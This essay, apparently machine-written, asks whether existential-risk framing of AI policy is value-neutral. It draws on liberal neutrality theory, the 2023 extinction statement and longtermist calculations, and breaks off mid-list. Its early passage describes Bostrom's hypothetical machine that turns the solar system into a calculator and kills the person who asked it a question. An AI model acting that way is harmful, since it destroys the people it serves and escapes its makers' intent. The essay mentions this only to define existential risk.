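# Is Existential-Risk Framing Value-Neutral? Objections from Culture, Justice and Interest, and the Replies

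## What does it mean to put survival first, and why is that called neutral?

Survival-first framing is the view that AI policy should first secure human survival and human control over AI systems, and settle its other aims afterwards. Its defenders call it neutral because people who disagree about religion, markets, equality and the good life can still agree that AI must not kill everyone. On this view, a government can start from survival without taking sides in those disputes, so the reasons for its policy are neutral even if the effects are not. Critics reply that the framing brings in priorities of its own, which they describe as longtermist (treating effects on the far future as a key moral priority), Western, or convenient for the companies that build AI.

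People might use AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system might pursue a goal its makers never intended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), gave an early example of the second danger: engineers ask a machine far more intelligent than any person to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so estimates of its likelihood are guesses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent probability that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as extinction. Whether someone accepts that figure does not settle whether they should think the framing fair.

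### Extinction and lost potential

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept both halves but specified potential for "desirable" development. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened the definition to a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the most obvious way to lose that potential, and Ord also includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

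The concept of existential risk covers both extinction and lost potential. An observer can identify extinction just by checking whether anyone is left, but identifying lost potential requires a view of what humanity could and should become. For example, Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation that continues in a terrible form, "with little or no value", so identifying one requires a judgement about its value.

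Bostrom's 2013 classification makes the dependence easier to see. It has four classes:

- Human extinction, before humanity reaches "technological maturity", which means a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches that level.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches it in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
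- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Bostrom grants that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination rest on value judgements, and that existential risk is therefore "in part an evaluative notion". He treats extinction and stagnation as purely descriptive, which is only partly right for stagnation. An economist could perhaps measure whether a society has come near the highest achievable productivity, but calling it a catastrophe when a society falls short is a value judgement. A world of modest technology might last a million years without settling another planet, while its people live well, keep their languages and faiths, and never die early. By Bostrom's criteria this would be permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe, because mature technology could have supported astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling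 lives. Anyone who does not count unlived lives as a loss, or who distrusts mastery of nature as an ideal, will see no catastrophe there. Bostrom's 2002 version used a still narrower standard, counting it as an existential disaster if human life continued but lost for ever the chance to develop into "posthumanity".

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds that, of the definitions now in use, only those based on premature extinction are free of evaluative terms, and that these are too narrow for what researchers in the field worry about. Broader definitions refer to the loss of humanity's potential. Suppose "potential" means the value of the best future still possible. Then a global dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown would destroy no potential, because the best future remains possible, yet it seems to be just the sort of event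 the concept should cover. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. An existential catastrophe is then roughly any event that removes a large fraction of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would remove. This definition handles the dictatorship well, but applying it requires a scale for valuing whole futures.

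*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that people more often use "existential risk" to mean only the end of the species. A speaker can therefore win agreement on this narrow sense, which almost everyone accepts, and then argue from the broad one, which many listeners would dispute if it were spelled out.

### The argument from survival

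Set out in steps, the case for neutrality runs as follows.

1. Every plan of life, whatever its aims, needs living people to carry it out.
2. So everyone has a reason to avoid human extinction.
3. So people can agree to secure survival before they settle their other values.

Bostrom comes close to making this argument. After presenting his main case in utilitarian terms, he considers how other moral views would judge extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams regards the human future as a vast shared project that deserves loyalty, and extinction would end it. For people who care about satisfying preferences, extinction would leave many strong preferences unmet. A democrat may suppose that most of the world's population would favour prevention after reasonable deliberation. Others think that each generation holds an inheritance in trust for the next, and many religious believers would condemn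 people who destroyed what God had made. The range of agreement is impressive, and none of it depends on counting future lives.

The premise about plans of life has a few exceptions. Bostrom mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope that people will stop reproducing, and Schopenhauer's argument that it would be better not to exist. In response, he admits that his definition of extinction disasters assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. Greaves adds thinkers who give relieving suffering strong priority over happiness, and others who believe that other animals would gain more from our disappearance than we would lose. A person may hold any of these views and still object to being killed by a machine.

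That objection is the real strength of the second step. An AI disaster of the kind described would kill people who are alive and have plans now, so the shared reason to avoid it is much firmer than the reason to avoid, say, a slow decline in births over many centuries. But my plans depend on me, the people I work and live with, and perhaps my grandchildren, not on the species lasting a million years or spreading through space. The people of the stagnant world above also have life plans and carry them out. The argument from survival therefore supports the extinction part of the definition but gives almost no support to the lost-potential part, except where a collapse or a tyranny is harsh enough to wreck nearly everyone's plans.

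The step from a shared reason to a shared first priority is much weaker. Everybody needs air, but a city council puts air first in its budget only if the air is in danger and spending would help. Whether a precondition of everything else should come first depends on how great the danger is, how much the proposed measure would reduce it, and what people must give up in exchange. These facts are open to dispute, and deciding whether the exchange is worthwhile requires the value judgments that the argument was meant to postpone. Bostrom acknowledges that the badness of an existential catastrophe, and the priority of preventing one, may vary substantially among moral theories. His own case for a very high priority rests on longtermist arithmetic, in which the future holds at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives.

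He also has an argument that suits a neutral standard better. If we are deeply unsure what is worth wanting, we should preserve our chance of finding out, which extinction would end. Ord similarly points out that societies usually learn by trial and error, but cannot try again after extinction. People with quite different values can share these reasons for special caution, though the reasons appeal less to someone who is already confident about what is good. Neither reason determines how much to spend.

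Human control of AI systems belongs in a neutral standard only if people who can no longer direct, correct or stop those systems are likely to lose their lives, or at least the power to pursue any plans of their own. Someone may be right to value control for its own sake, but that is a further value that others can accept or reject.

### The statement of May 2023

The model case of survival-first framing is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its signatories declared that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other society-wide dangers. According to a short preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks of advanced AI, and the public list of signatories was meant to show them how many experts shared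 that concern.

Hundreds of people signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) first names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Meta's leaders did not sign. Other signatories included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the Taiwanese minister Audrey Tang, a former president of Estonia, a member of the US Congress, and professors at Chinese universities. The list is good evidence that survival can unite people who otherwise disagree, but it covers only experts and public figures, many of them from the same few American and British institutions.

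The sentence attracted this range of signatories partly because it contains so little. Under the Center's launch post on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a commenter remarked that brevity was essential because each further claim would lose someone's signature. The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how AI would cause extinction, and it doesn't specify who should act or who should pay. It calls for "a" global priority, without placing that priority above poverty, discrimination or war. Other commenters interpreted it in different ways. One asked which danger the signatories had in mind, having heard people mention everything from deepfakes to designer pathogens. Another complained that nuclear war cannot cause extinction, so the comparison made AI sound less dangerous than it is. A third reported that the security expert Bruce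 Schneier, a signatory, had since written that he had focused on the comparisons and overlooked the word "extinction".

In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, went further than the sentence and called for guardrails, new institutions and an effort equal to the one that had lowered the risk of nuclear war. The release also said that the world must deal with the harms AI already causes, so the organisers did not present these harms and existential risk as competing priorities.

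According to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the warning of extinction to the European Parliament that September. The Center helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that proposed an oversight board, compulsory safety tests and legal liability for large developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A few months before the statement, another American non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had asked for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful systems.

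### Value, rank and policy

The wish that humanity should survive can motivate a halt, a liability law or a speech in Strasbourg, so it helps to separate three claims that speakers on both sides often treat as one.

The value claim is that people value human survival. It is the least controversial of the three claims, and the argument from survival supports it well. The rank claim is that survival should come first when it competes with other aims for money, attention or political effort. Anyone who makes this claim must compare survival with those aims, saying what they are and how much of them to give up. The policy claim is that a particular measure follows, such as a pause, a licence or a treaty. It depends on evidence that the measure works and on a judgement about who should bear its burdens.

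Someone can accept the value claim without accepting the other two. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* argued that a pause in AI development might delay medical advances that would save people now living. The commenter said that supporting a pause therefore requires either thinking disaster is highly probable or giving great weight to utilitarian or longtermist ethics. This person cares about extinction but doubts that the concern justifies a pause without such contested values or a high probability of disaster. The 2023 statement falls somewhere between a claim about value and a claim about rank. Its signatories gave AI risk high priority by placing it beside nuclear war, but did not rank the risks against each other.

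An objection can likewise refute one claim without refuting the others. If a law meant to reduce extinction risk mainly protects large companies from competitors, that counts against the law, but it does not show that survival is a Western value or a minor one.

### The parties and their charges

Existential-risk researchers come largely from philosophy and computer science. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk works on the same questions. AI-ethics critics study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation (Hoes and Gilardi), and many of them regard extinction as speculation. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. They want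 regulators to look instead at how companies and states build AI into society. Decolonial scholars examine how the habits of empire persist in present-day knowledge and trade, and Indigenous scholars write from the experience and traditions of peoples whom colonisers dispossessed. Governments must decide what to require. The leading companies build the AI systems, and several of their heads have signed the warning about them.

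The camps overlap. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed the 2023 statement, and Hoes and Gilardi cite her work for the view that existential and immediate risks need not exclude each other.

Between them the critics bring these charges:

- The case against extinction relies on longtermism, and so on a disputed view of what we owe to people who do not yet exist.
- Bostrom's grading of disasters by scope sets the threshold in the wrong place: *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that it excludes genocide, because a genocide strikes one people and not the whole species.
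- Some Indigenous peoples have already lived through the end of their world, and a catastrophe that lies wholly in the future leaves them out.
- Human control over AI is the ideal of a particular culture, which pictures people as masters and everything else as tools.
- Talk of extinction takes attention, money and regulation away from present harms.
- The framing helps the companies that already lead, and in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* a critic dismissed the 2023 statement as "self-serving hype".
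- When governments slow or restrict AI, much of the cost falls on poorer countries that had little part in creating the danger.
- Rich Western countries present their own fear as the priority of the whole world.

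## In what sense could a survival-first policy be neutral?

Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a government should be neutral among its citizens' ideas of a good life, which they call conceptions of the good. On the usual liberal view, the state should not use its power to favour either a monk's conception or a stockbroker's.

Everyone in this debate treats neutrality as compatible with having some values. The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), calls it a "downstream" value, meaning that a state can decide to be neutral for reasons that are not neutral, much as a country might stay out of its neighbours' quarrel to stay friends with a third country. Patten's own reason is that people should have a fair opportunity to live by the conception of the good they actually hold. Some critics reject the liberal starting point. Peetush (2003),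 in *Kymlicka, Multiculturalism, and Non-Western Nations*, argues that the theory of Will Kymlicka, a leading liberal, runs into serious problems when Kymlicka applies it to the self-determination of Aboriginal peoples.

A survival-first policy likewise rests on a value, since it treats people's deaths as bad. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether such a policy can still be neutral among conceptions of the good:

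- Neutrality of justification. A state breaks it when its fundamental reason for a policy includes a judgement that one conception of the good is better or worse than another.
- Neutrality of aim. A state breaks it when it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful.
- Neutrality of effect. A state breaks it when a policy leaves some conceptions of the good better placed than others and the state does nothing to offset the difference.
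- Neutrality of procedure. A state has it when people can defend the way it reached a decision by appealing only to values such as impartiality, consistency and an equal chance to be heard.
- Neutrality of treatment. A state breaks it when its policies accommodate some conceptions of the good more than others.

A policy can have a neutral justification without having a neutral aim. If a government subsidises opera because tourists pay to hear it, its aim of helping opera favours one taste, but its reason is the money, which implies nothing about whether opera is worth hearing.

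### Why most liberals gave up on equal effects

Many people first take "neutral" to mean having equal effects. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), quoted in Lehning's *Liberalism and Capabilities* (1990), Joseph Raz described a demanding version in which the state would have to give people equal opportunities to choose any conception of the good, "with an equal prospect of realizing it". Raz rejected neutrality in every form because he thought governments should help people to live well and discourage "evil or empty" ways of life. Lehning defends neutrality but weakens the requirement to a reasonable opportunity for each citizen.

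In *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993), John Rawls gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable. Any free society influences which ways of life last and win followers, and he thought it futile to try to counteract this. For example, a religion that can survive only by controlling the state and persecuting its rivals will dwindle wherever people are free to leave it. Rawls kept neutrality of aim, though people may pursue only conceptions of the good that respect the principles of justice. He did not claim neutrality of procedure for his theory, because its principles express substantive ideas about persons and society.

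In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), Kymlicka defended liberals against the complaint that their state favours individualists. He distinguished justificatory neutrality from consequential neutrality, or neutrality of effect, and argued that liberals need only the first. In Patten's retelling of the argument, basic liberties make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their members, and a fair division of resources makes life harder for anyone with expensive tastes. Liberals do not regret these results or think that they owe the losers compensation, so they cannot really believe in a duty to equalise effects.

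The argument works against a duty to equalise everything, but critics think liberals rely on it too much. Lawmakers often know in advance who will bear the burden of a law, and a respectable reason for the law doesn't make that burden accidental. Suppose a city bans all blades in public places to prevent stabbings, knowing that observant Sikhs carry a ceremonial dagger. The council's reason and aim are both neutral, yet it could have written an exemption. Nobody can equalise every effect of every law, but that is a poor excuse for ignoring an effect the council foresaw and could easily have avoided. In an Oxford thesis, Tahzib (2019) gives neutrality consequential, justificatory and intentional dimensions rather than choosing a single test.

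Rawls conceded that "neutral" may be the wrong word for a state in which some ways of life die out, and said that the important question is whether the state treats their followers justly. Critics can therefore still press their complaint by arguing directly about fairness.

Patten proposes neutrality of treatment as a better test than either a policy's reasons or its effects. He thinks a test based on reasons alone is too weak. A legislature might establish the majority's church only to increase the state's authority, without judging whether the church's doctrine is true. That law would pass the test, yet an official church is the textbook case of a state that is not neutral. A test based on effects is too strong, because almost every policy fails it.

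Patten judges neutrality by comparing how the state treats rival ways of life. If it taxes the goods used in one at 15 percent and those used in another at 25 percent, it treats them unequally, whatever its reason and even if nobody changes their habits. A town that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket equally, even if many people want softball and too few want cricket to make up a game. Patten thinks unequal treatment counts against a policy, but a weighty enough goal can justify it. The justification must be especially strong if the burden falls on religion, family or another commitment central to someone's life.

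### A pause on training, test by test

A government might forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power for three years. It might argue that models above that limit may be able to kill very large numbers of people, or help someone else do so, that nobody can yet test for this reliably, and that a pause gives researchers time to learn how. If the danger is real and the pause reduces it, everyone gains from the lower risk, but the other gains and losses are uneven.

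| Better placed | Worse placed |
|---|---|
| People whose work or craft larger models would replace | Patients who would have benefited from faster medical research |
| Communities that want fewer machines in their lives | Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to outgrow human limits |
| Companies that already sell models near the limit | New companies and poorer countries that hoped to catch up |

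**Justification.** The pause can pass this test, but only if the government has the right reason for it. A legislator might support the same rule because they believe that only God should make minds, or that trillions of unborn people outweigh everyone now living. If either were the government's fundamental reason, the rule would fail the test even if its wording stayed the same.

Patten also requires a neutral reason to be plausible and weighty, so the size of the danger matters. If a pause lowered the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, it would save about eight million living people on average, which people can care about without a theory of future generations. If it lowered the chance by one in a hundred billion, it would save less than a tenth of one living person on average, and the reason would be weighty only if we also counted something like Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future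 lives. A neutral justification is therefore available if and only if the danger to people now alive is large enough to outweigh the drawbacks of the pause.

Sceptics' rejection of the forecast does not by itself defeat the reason. Rawls asks what reasons citizens "may reasonably give one another" on fundamental questions when they cannot agree about religion or philosophy. An estimate that opponents can examine and dispute is such a reason, unlike a private revelation. But people differ in how much they would give up to avoid a danger that nobody can measure, so a cautious person and a bold one may draw opposite conclusions about the pause from the same evidence. I think this is the weakest point in the claim to neutral justification, because attitudes to risk are closely tied to ideas of how to live.

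The pause is neutral in aim if the government's real reason for it is the danger it cites. It would not be neutral if officials were using that danger as a pretext to hold back transhumanists or shelter a favoured company.

**Effect.** A three-year pause on larger models would not be neutral in its effects. Patten distinguishes two ways a conception of the good can succeed. It can win adherents, or it can become easier for its existing adherents to live by. The pause might not change anyone's mind about transhumanism, but it would make transhumanist plans harder to carry out, and some of the people who hold them would die waiting. Doing nothing isn't neutral in its effects either, because companies would keep training larger models, and people who want human teachers and translators may find fewer of them. Merely showing that some people lose would therefore count against every possible AI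 policy, including having none. A critic needs to name a loss that the government foresaw and could have reduced, perhaps by exempting models that serve only medical research.

Whether the pause is neutral in **procedure** depends on how it was adopted, which its text alone can't show. A parliament that heard patients, new companies and frightened citizens on equal terms could claim a neutral procedure, but a closed committee of company heads could not. Even the parliament would leave out foreigners who are affected by the pause but have no vote there.

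**Treatment.** Whether the pause treats people neutrally depends on how it is drafted. Protection from a mass killing, like the fire brigade, helps people with almost any conception of the good. But the pause provides that protection by restricting one activity that matters much more to some people than to others. Patten discusses a special tax on lacrosse. Anyone can avoid it by playing something else, but it is still unfair because it makes lacrosse enthusiasts pay for services that everyone uses. The pause differs from that tax because it restricts the alleged source of the danger, the training of very large models, whereas lacrosse endangers nobody. In this respect the pause is closer to a ban on keeping explosives at home.

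Exemptions could undermine this defence. Suppose the government licensed a single company to keep training because one site is easier to guard than ten. The reason would be safety, which everyone values, but the licence would resemble the official church in giving one party a legal privilege for a neutral reason. A country with no advanced chips is more like the cricketers, since it has the same right as anyone else to train models below the limit but cannot use it.

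Patten denies equal accommodation to conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. This rules out a complaint about treatment from someone who hopes that machines will replace the rest of us, but not from someone who wants only to alter her own body.

On this accounting, the pause can be neutral in its justification and aim, cannot be neutral in its effects, and may or may not be neutral in procedure and treatment. Many liberals would accept that. *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, argues that a law may treat people differently if the state can justify it publicly. Some defenders of the pause may not need even this much. Lehning, following the philosopher Peter de Marneffe, defends neutrality only for the constitution, not for the reasons behind every law. If that is right, a legislature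 may pass a temporary pause for reasons that some citizens do not share, as it may pass a law to protect wild birds. This argument is less convincing for a permanent worldwide ban, which would shape the basic terms on which everyone lives.

### Choosing what comes first

All these tests apply to a policy that somebody has already proposed. But a government with limited time must also choose which shared concern to take up first, and that choice may favour some people's values even if every item on the agenda is neutral.

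Suppose the members of a legislature all want to prevent an AI catastrophe and to stop wrongful arrests caused by faulty face recognition, but have time for only one bill this year. Two members could agree on every forecast and still disagree about which bill should come first, because one gives more weight to injustices already happening and the other to how much might be lost. Putting either bill first therefore means favoring one member's weighting over the other's.

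Rawls's theory illustrates how much argument a ranking can need. Pomona College's teaching handout *Rawls on liberty* sets out his rule that the principles of justice stand in "lexical order", which means the state may consider a lower principle only once it has satisfied the higher one. Liberty comes first, so the state can restrict it only for the sake of liberty. Rawls defended this order as part of his theory of justice.

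A strict lexical order that put survival first would be absurd. A government would have to fund every reduction in extinction risk, however tiny, before it spent anything on schools, and since the risk never falls to zero, it would never fund schools. So anyone who wants to secure survival before pursuing other aims must say what level of risk is acceptable, and that depends partly on how much the other aims are worth.

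The political philosopher Michael Sandel draws a related point from the debate over slavery in *Political Liberalism* (1994), his review of Rawls's book of the same name. In 1858 Senator Stephen Douglas argued that Americans would never agree about the morality of slavery, so national politics should set the question aside and let each territory decide. Abraham Lincoln answered that this was reasonable only for someone who did not think slavery a great wrong. By putting civil peace first, Douglas had taken a side in the moral dispute he claimed to avoid. Critics can say the same of a government that puts extinction before discrimination, because it assumes that discrimination can wait.

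The comparison is limited because Douglas's policy would have allowed slavery to continue, whereas a law against dangerous models need not prolong any wrongful arrest. The criticism applies only where the two concerns compete for time, money or attention.

Defenders of survival-first framing also reply that urgency and irreversibility are reasons anyone can accept. An emergency nurse treats the patient who is bleeding to death before the one with a broken wrist, and neither patient has to share her religion to understand why. A government can still pass the face-recognition law a year late, but nobody gets a second try after extinction, as Ord pointed out. Lehning reports the philosopher Charles Larmore's related view that a state needs to be neutral only about ideas of the good that people in its society actually dispute. If they all agree that irreversible disasters deserve special caution,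 the state may act on that agreement.

This reply supports some priority for survival, but less than its defenders often want. Other harms are urgent and irreversible too. If the police jail a man after a false match, he cannot get those years back, and a language is lost when its last speakers die. Extinction is different because it would be irreversible for everyone. But the nurse mostly compares dangers to life and health, for which her ward has settled rules. The legislature has to compare a small chance of everyone's death with a certain injustice to a few, and people who accept every fact about urgency can still disagree about how to weigh the two.

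The reply is strongest when "first" means first in time. Someone leaving for a wedding locks the door first, without thinking that the lock matters more than the wedding. Similarly, a government can adopt a cheap safeguard first because it will soon be too late to do so, then turn to goals it considers just as important. But if the safeguard is expensive or takes years of political effort, putting it first in time amounts to treating it as more important, and the defender needs a further argument.

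A fair procedure can help. Legislators could vote on which problems to address first after hearing from the people who would have to wait, or a randomly chosen assembly of citizens could recommend an order. The agenda would still express values, but the people affected would have had a say in which ones.

### A key to the charges

The critics' charges allege different kinds of non-neutrality, so a reply to one may leave another untouched.

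| Charge | Kind of non-neutrality alleged |
|---|---|
| The case against extinction relies on longtermism | Justification |
| The threshold for catastrophe leaves out genocide | Agenda-setting, and justification if the threshold rests on a disputed scale of value |
| A catastrophe wholly in the future leaves out peoples who have already suffered one | Agenda-setting |
| Human control is the ideal of a particular culture | Justification |
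| Talk of extinction displaces present harms | Agenda-setting and effect |
| The framing helps the leading companies | Effect; also aim, if that is its purpose, and treatment, if rules exempt them |
| Poorer countries pay when governments slow or restrict AI | Effect; also treatment, if the rules give richer countries privileges |
| Rich Western countries present their own fear as the world's priority | Procedure and agenda-setting |

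## Does the case against extinction depend on longtermism?

The first charge in that table is that a survival-first policy has no neutral justification if the case against extinction works only by counting people who may one day live. One way to test this charge is to leave all future people out of the calculation and see how much of the case remains.

### How a tiny cut in risk outweighs everything else

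Both critics and followers quote a calculation from Bostrom's 2013 paper. He assumes that a person's life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or whether the person exists yet. He presents these assumptions as a simplified version of one class of moral theories and doesn't argue that they are correct.

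The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and Bostrom supposes that a billion people could live on it sustainably. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of about a century each, all of which extinction would prevent. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, would therefore save a hundred million lives in expectation, which is worth a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

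Bostrom's larger estimate, which includes people who settle other planets and minds that run on computers, is 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. He writes that even if this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would have 100 billion times the value of saving a billion people. (His inputs actually give a result ten billion times larger.) He says one might therefore argue that the smallest cut in existential risk is worth more than any "ordinary" good, such as saving a billion people for certain.

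He turns this into a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and grants that there are other moral ends. But the arithmetic itself doesn't limit what people should give up, so any limit has to come from some other principle, such as respect for rights.

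These totals assume that humanity, once past the present danger, lasts for a billion years. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. His first objection concerns how risk accumulates over time. For humanity to have an even chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk per century could be no more than about one in fourteen million. Ord estimates the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six.

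If the risk stayed at one in six per century forever, preventing a disaster this century would gain humanity about six more centuries on average. With Bostrom's billion people per century, that is six billion lives instead of 10<sup>16</sup>. The tiny cut in risk he considers would then save an expected 60 lives rather than a hundred million.

Longtermists can reply that the risk will fall. Ord hopes that humanity can reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is minimal. Even with only a 1 percent chance that humanity becomes safe enough to last the full billion years, the expected future still contains 10<sup>14</sup> lives, and the tiny cut in risk is worth a million of them. But the longtermist case then depends on a forecast about the next billion years as well as a disputed theory of value, so it is even less suitable as a reason that all citizens could share.

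### What the critics object to

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former visiting scholar at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, attacked this reasoning in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres imagines Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill in front of two buttons, one that would save a million living people and one that would very slightly raise the chance that 10<sup>14</sup> unborn people come to exist. Greaves and MacAskill had estimated that, with that many lives to come, cutting extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives, so Torres says they would have to toss a coin. They had also written that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers", where the short run could mean a hundred or even a thousand years.

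Torres also quotes a 2013 doctoral thesis by the longtermist Nick Beckstead. Beckstead thought it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because workers in rich countries produce and innovate more. This example is the most damaging to claims of neutrality, because Beckstead's equal concern for everyone who will ever live led him to rank living people by their effect on the future.

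Torres sometimes claims too much. Torres infers from Bostrom's numbers that he would have governments sacrifice billions of people for a minute reduction in risk. Bostrom does not say this, and he denies that maxipok is valid without exception. The inference is still a fair warning about what could happen if officials relied on the arithmetic alone.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary objects to longtermism's method, so better numbers would not answer her. She argues that longtermists try to judge wellbeing from no particular standpoint so that they can add it up across continents and millennia, and that anyone who views the world this way cannot recognise injustice. To understand what is wrong with sustained violence against an Indigenous people, for example, an observer has to know the history of that violence and the institutions that keep it going.

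Crary therefore also rejects the philosopher Peter Singer's milder position. He wants to help people out of poverty now, because that is about as likely as anything else to improve the long-run future and does good in any case. She replies that his method still misses the unjust structures that keep people poor.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, makes a related objection about AI policy. It describes an "illusion of neutrality", in which a calculation that starts from extinction looks impartial because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Anyone can multiply a small probability by a trillion lives, but nobody knows what number to put on dignity or a fair trial. Rights therefore count for less in the calculation because they are "less mathematically tractable", and utilitarian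 reasoning prevails without anyone having to argue that it is better than the alternatives.

Loi and colleagues also object to false precision. We can estimate a coin's odds by tossing it many times, but estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe come from expert opinion. This objection is strongest against the smallest numbers. No one can tell whether a new safety institute has lowered the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point or raised it by the same amount. A claim that it lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is also uncertain, but people can at least argue about it by looking at what the institute does.

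Two researchers working inside the field reached a similar diagnosis. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and find three beliefs in it:

- Transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable for people to become posthuman.
- Total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total amount of wellbeing, partly by bringing more happy people into existence.
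- Strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long run.

Cremer and Kemp think that few people hold all three views. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6 percent favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were men. These figures describe philosophers and transhumanists rather than the public, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked.

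They also see a strong case that people with many different values should be concerned about extinction, but concede that there is no compelling case that those people should be longtermists. This concession matters more than the survey figures. Torres agreed two years later in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023). Torres sees no reason to care about "existential risk" if it means the loss of a techno-utopian future, but says "of course you should" care if it means that everyone dies, because you and your family would die too. Torres's remaining objection to the warnings about AI is that nobody has given a plausible account of how it would kill everyone.

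### Counting only the living

In the example of the pause, extinction risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 8.2 million lives on average, about the population of New York City. The table compares the lives saved by this cut and by smaller ones with the two estimates of future lives.

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Living people saved, on average | Future lives, if humanity then lasts a billion years | Future lives, if the risk stays at one in six per century |
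|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.2 million | 10 trillion | 6 million |
| 0.001 percentage points | 82,000 | 100 billion | 60,000 |
| One millionth of a percentage point | 82 | 100 million | 60 |

The first row gives a strong reason to act, even if we ignore the future columns. Saving the 82 people in the last row is worthwhile, but a government could save more by repairing a few dangerous junctions. Longtermism makes the last row seem as urgent as the first.

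Crary might object that this argument still adds people up, even if it counts only the living. But the case against extinction can also start from rights, which Loi and colleagues want to protect. If a company exposes everyone on Earth to a risk of death without asking them, each person has her own complaint, which doesn't depend on how many others are at risk. Rights don't settle, however, how large a risk must be to violate them. Drivers impose small risks on pedestrians every day, and few people think careful driving violates anyone's rights.

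Delaying AI is also harder to justify if future people are left out. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If pausing AI for a year delayed, by a year, treatments that would have prevented one death in seven, more than eight million people would die, cancelling the benefit of a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. A longtermist who expects the same cut to yield ten trillion future lives can consider those deaths negligible by comparison, but someone who counts only the living may reasonably want a shorter pause or none at all.

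### What a government would pay

An ordinary finance ministry could use a version of this argument. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

1. They take Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85 percent per decade.
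2. They list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including new vaccines, a network to detect unfamiliar pathogens in waterways, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that the whole package would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points.
3. The catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
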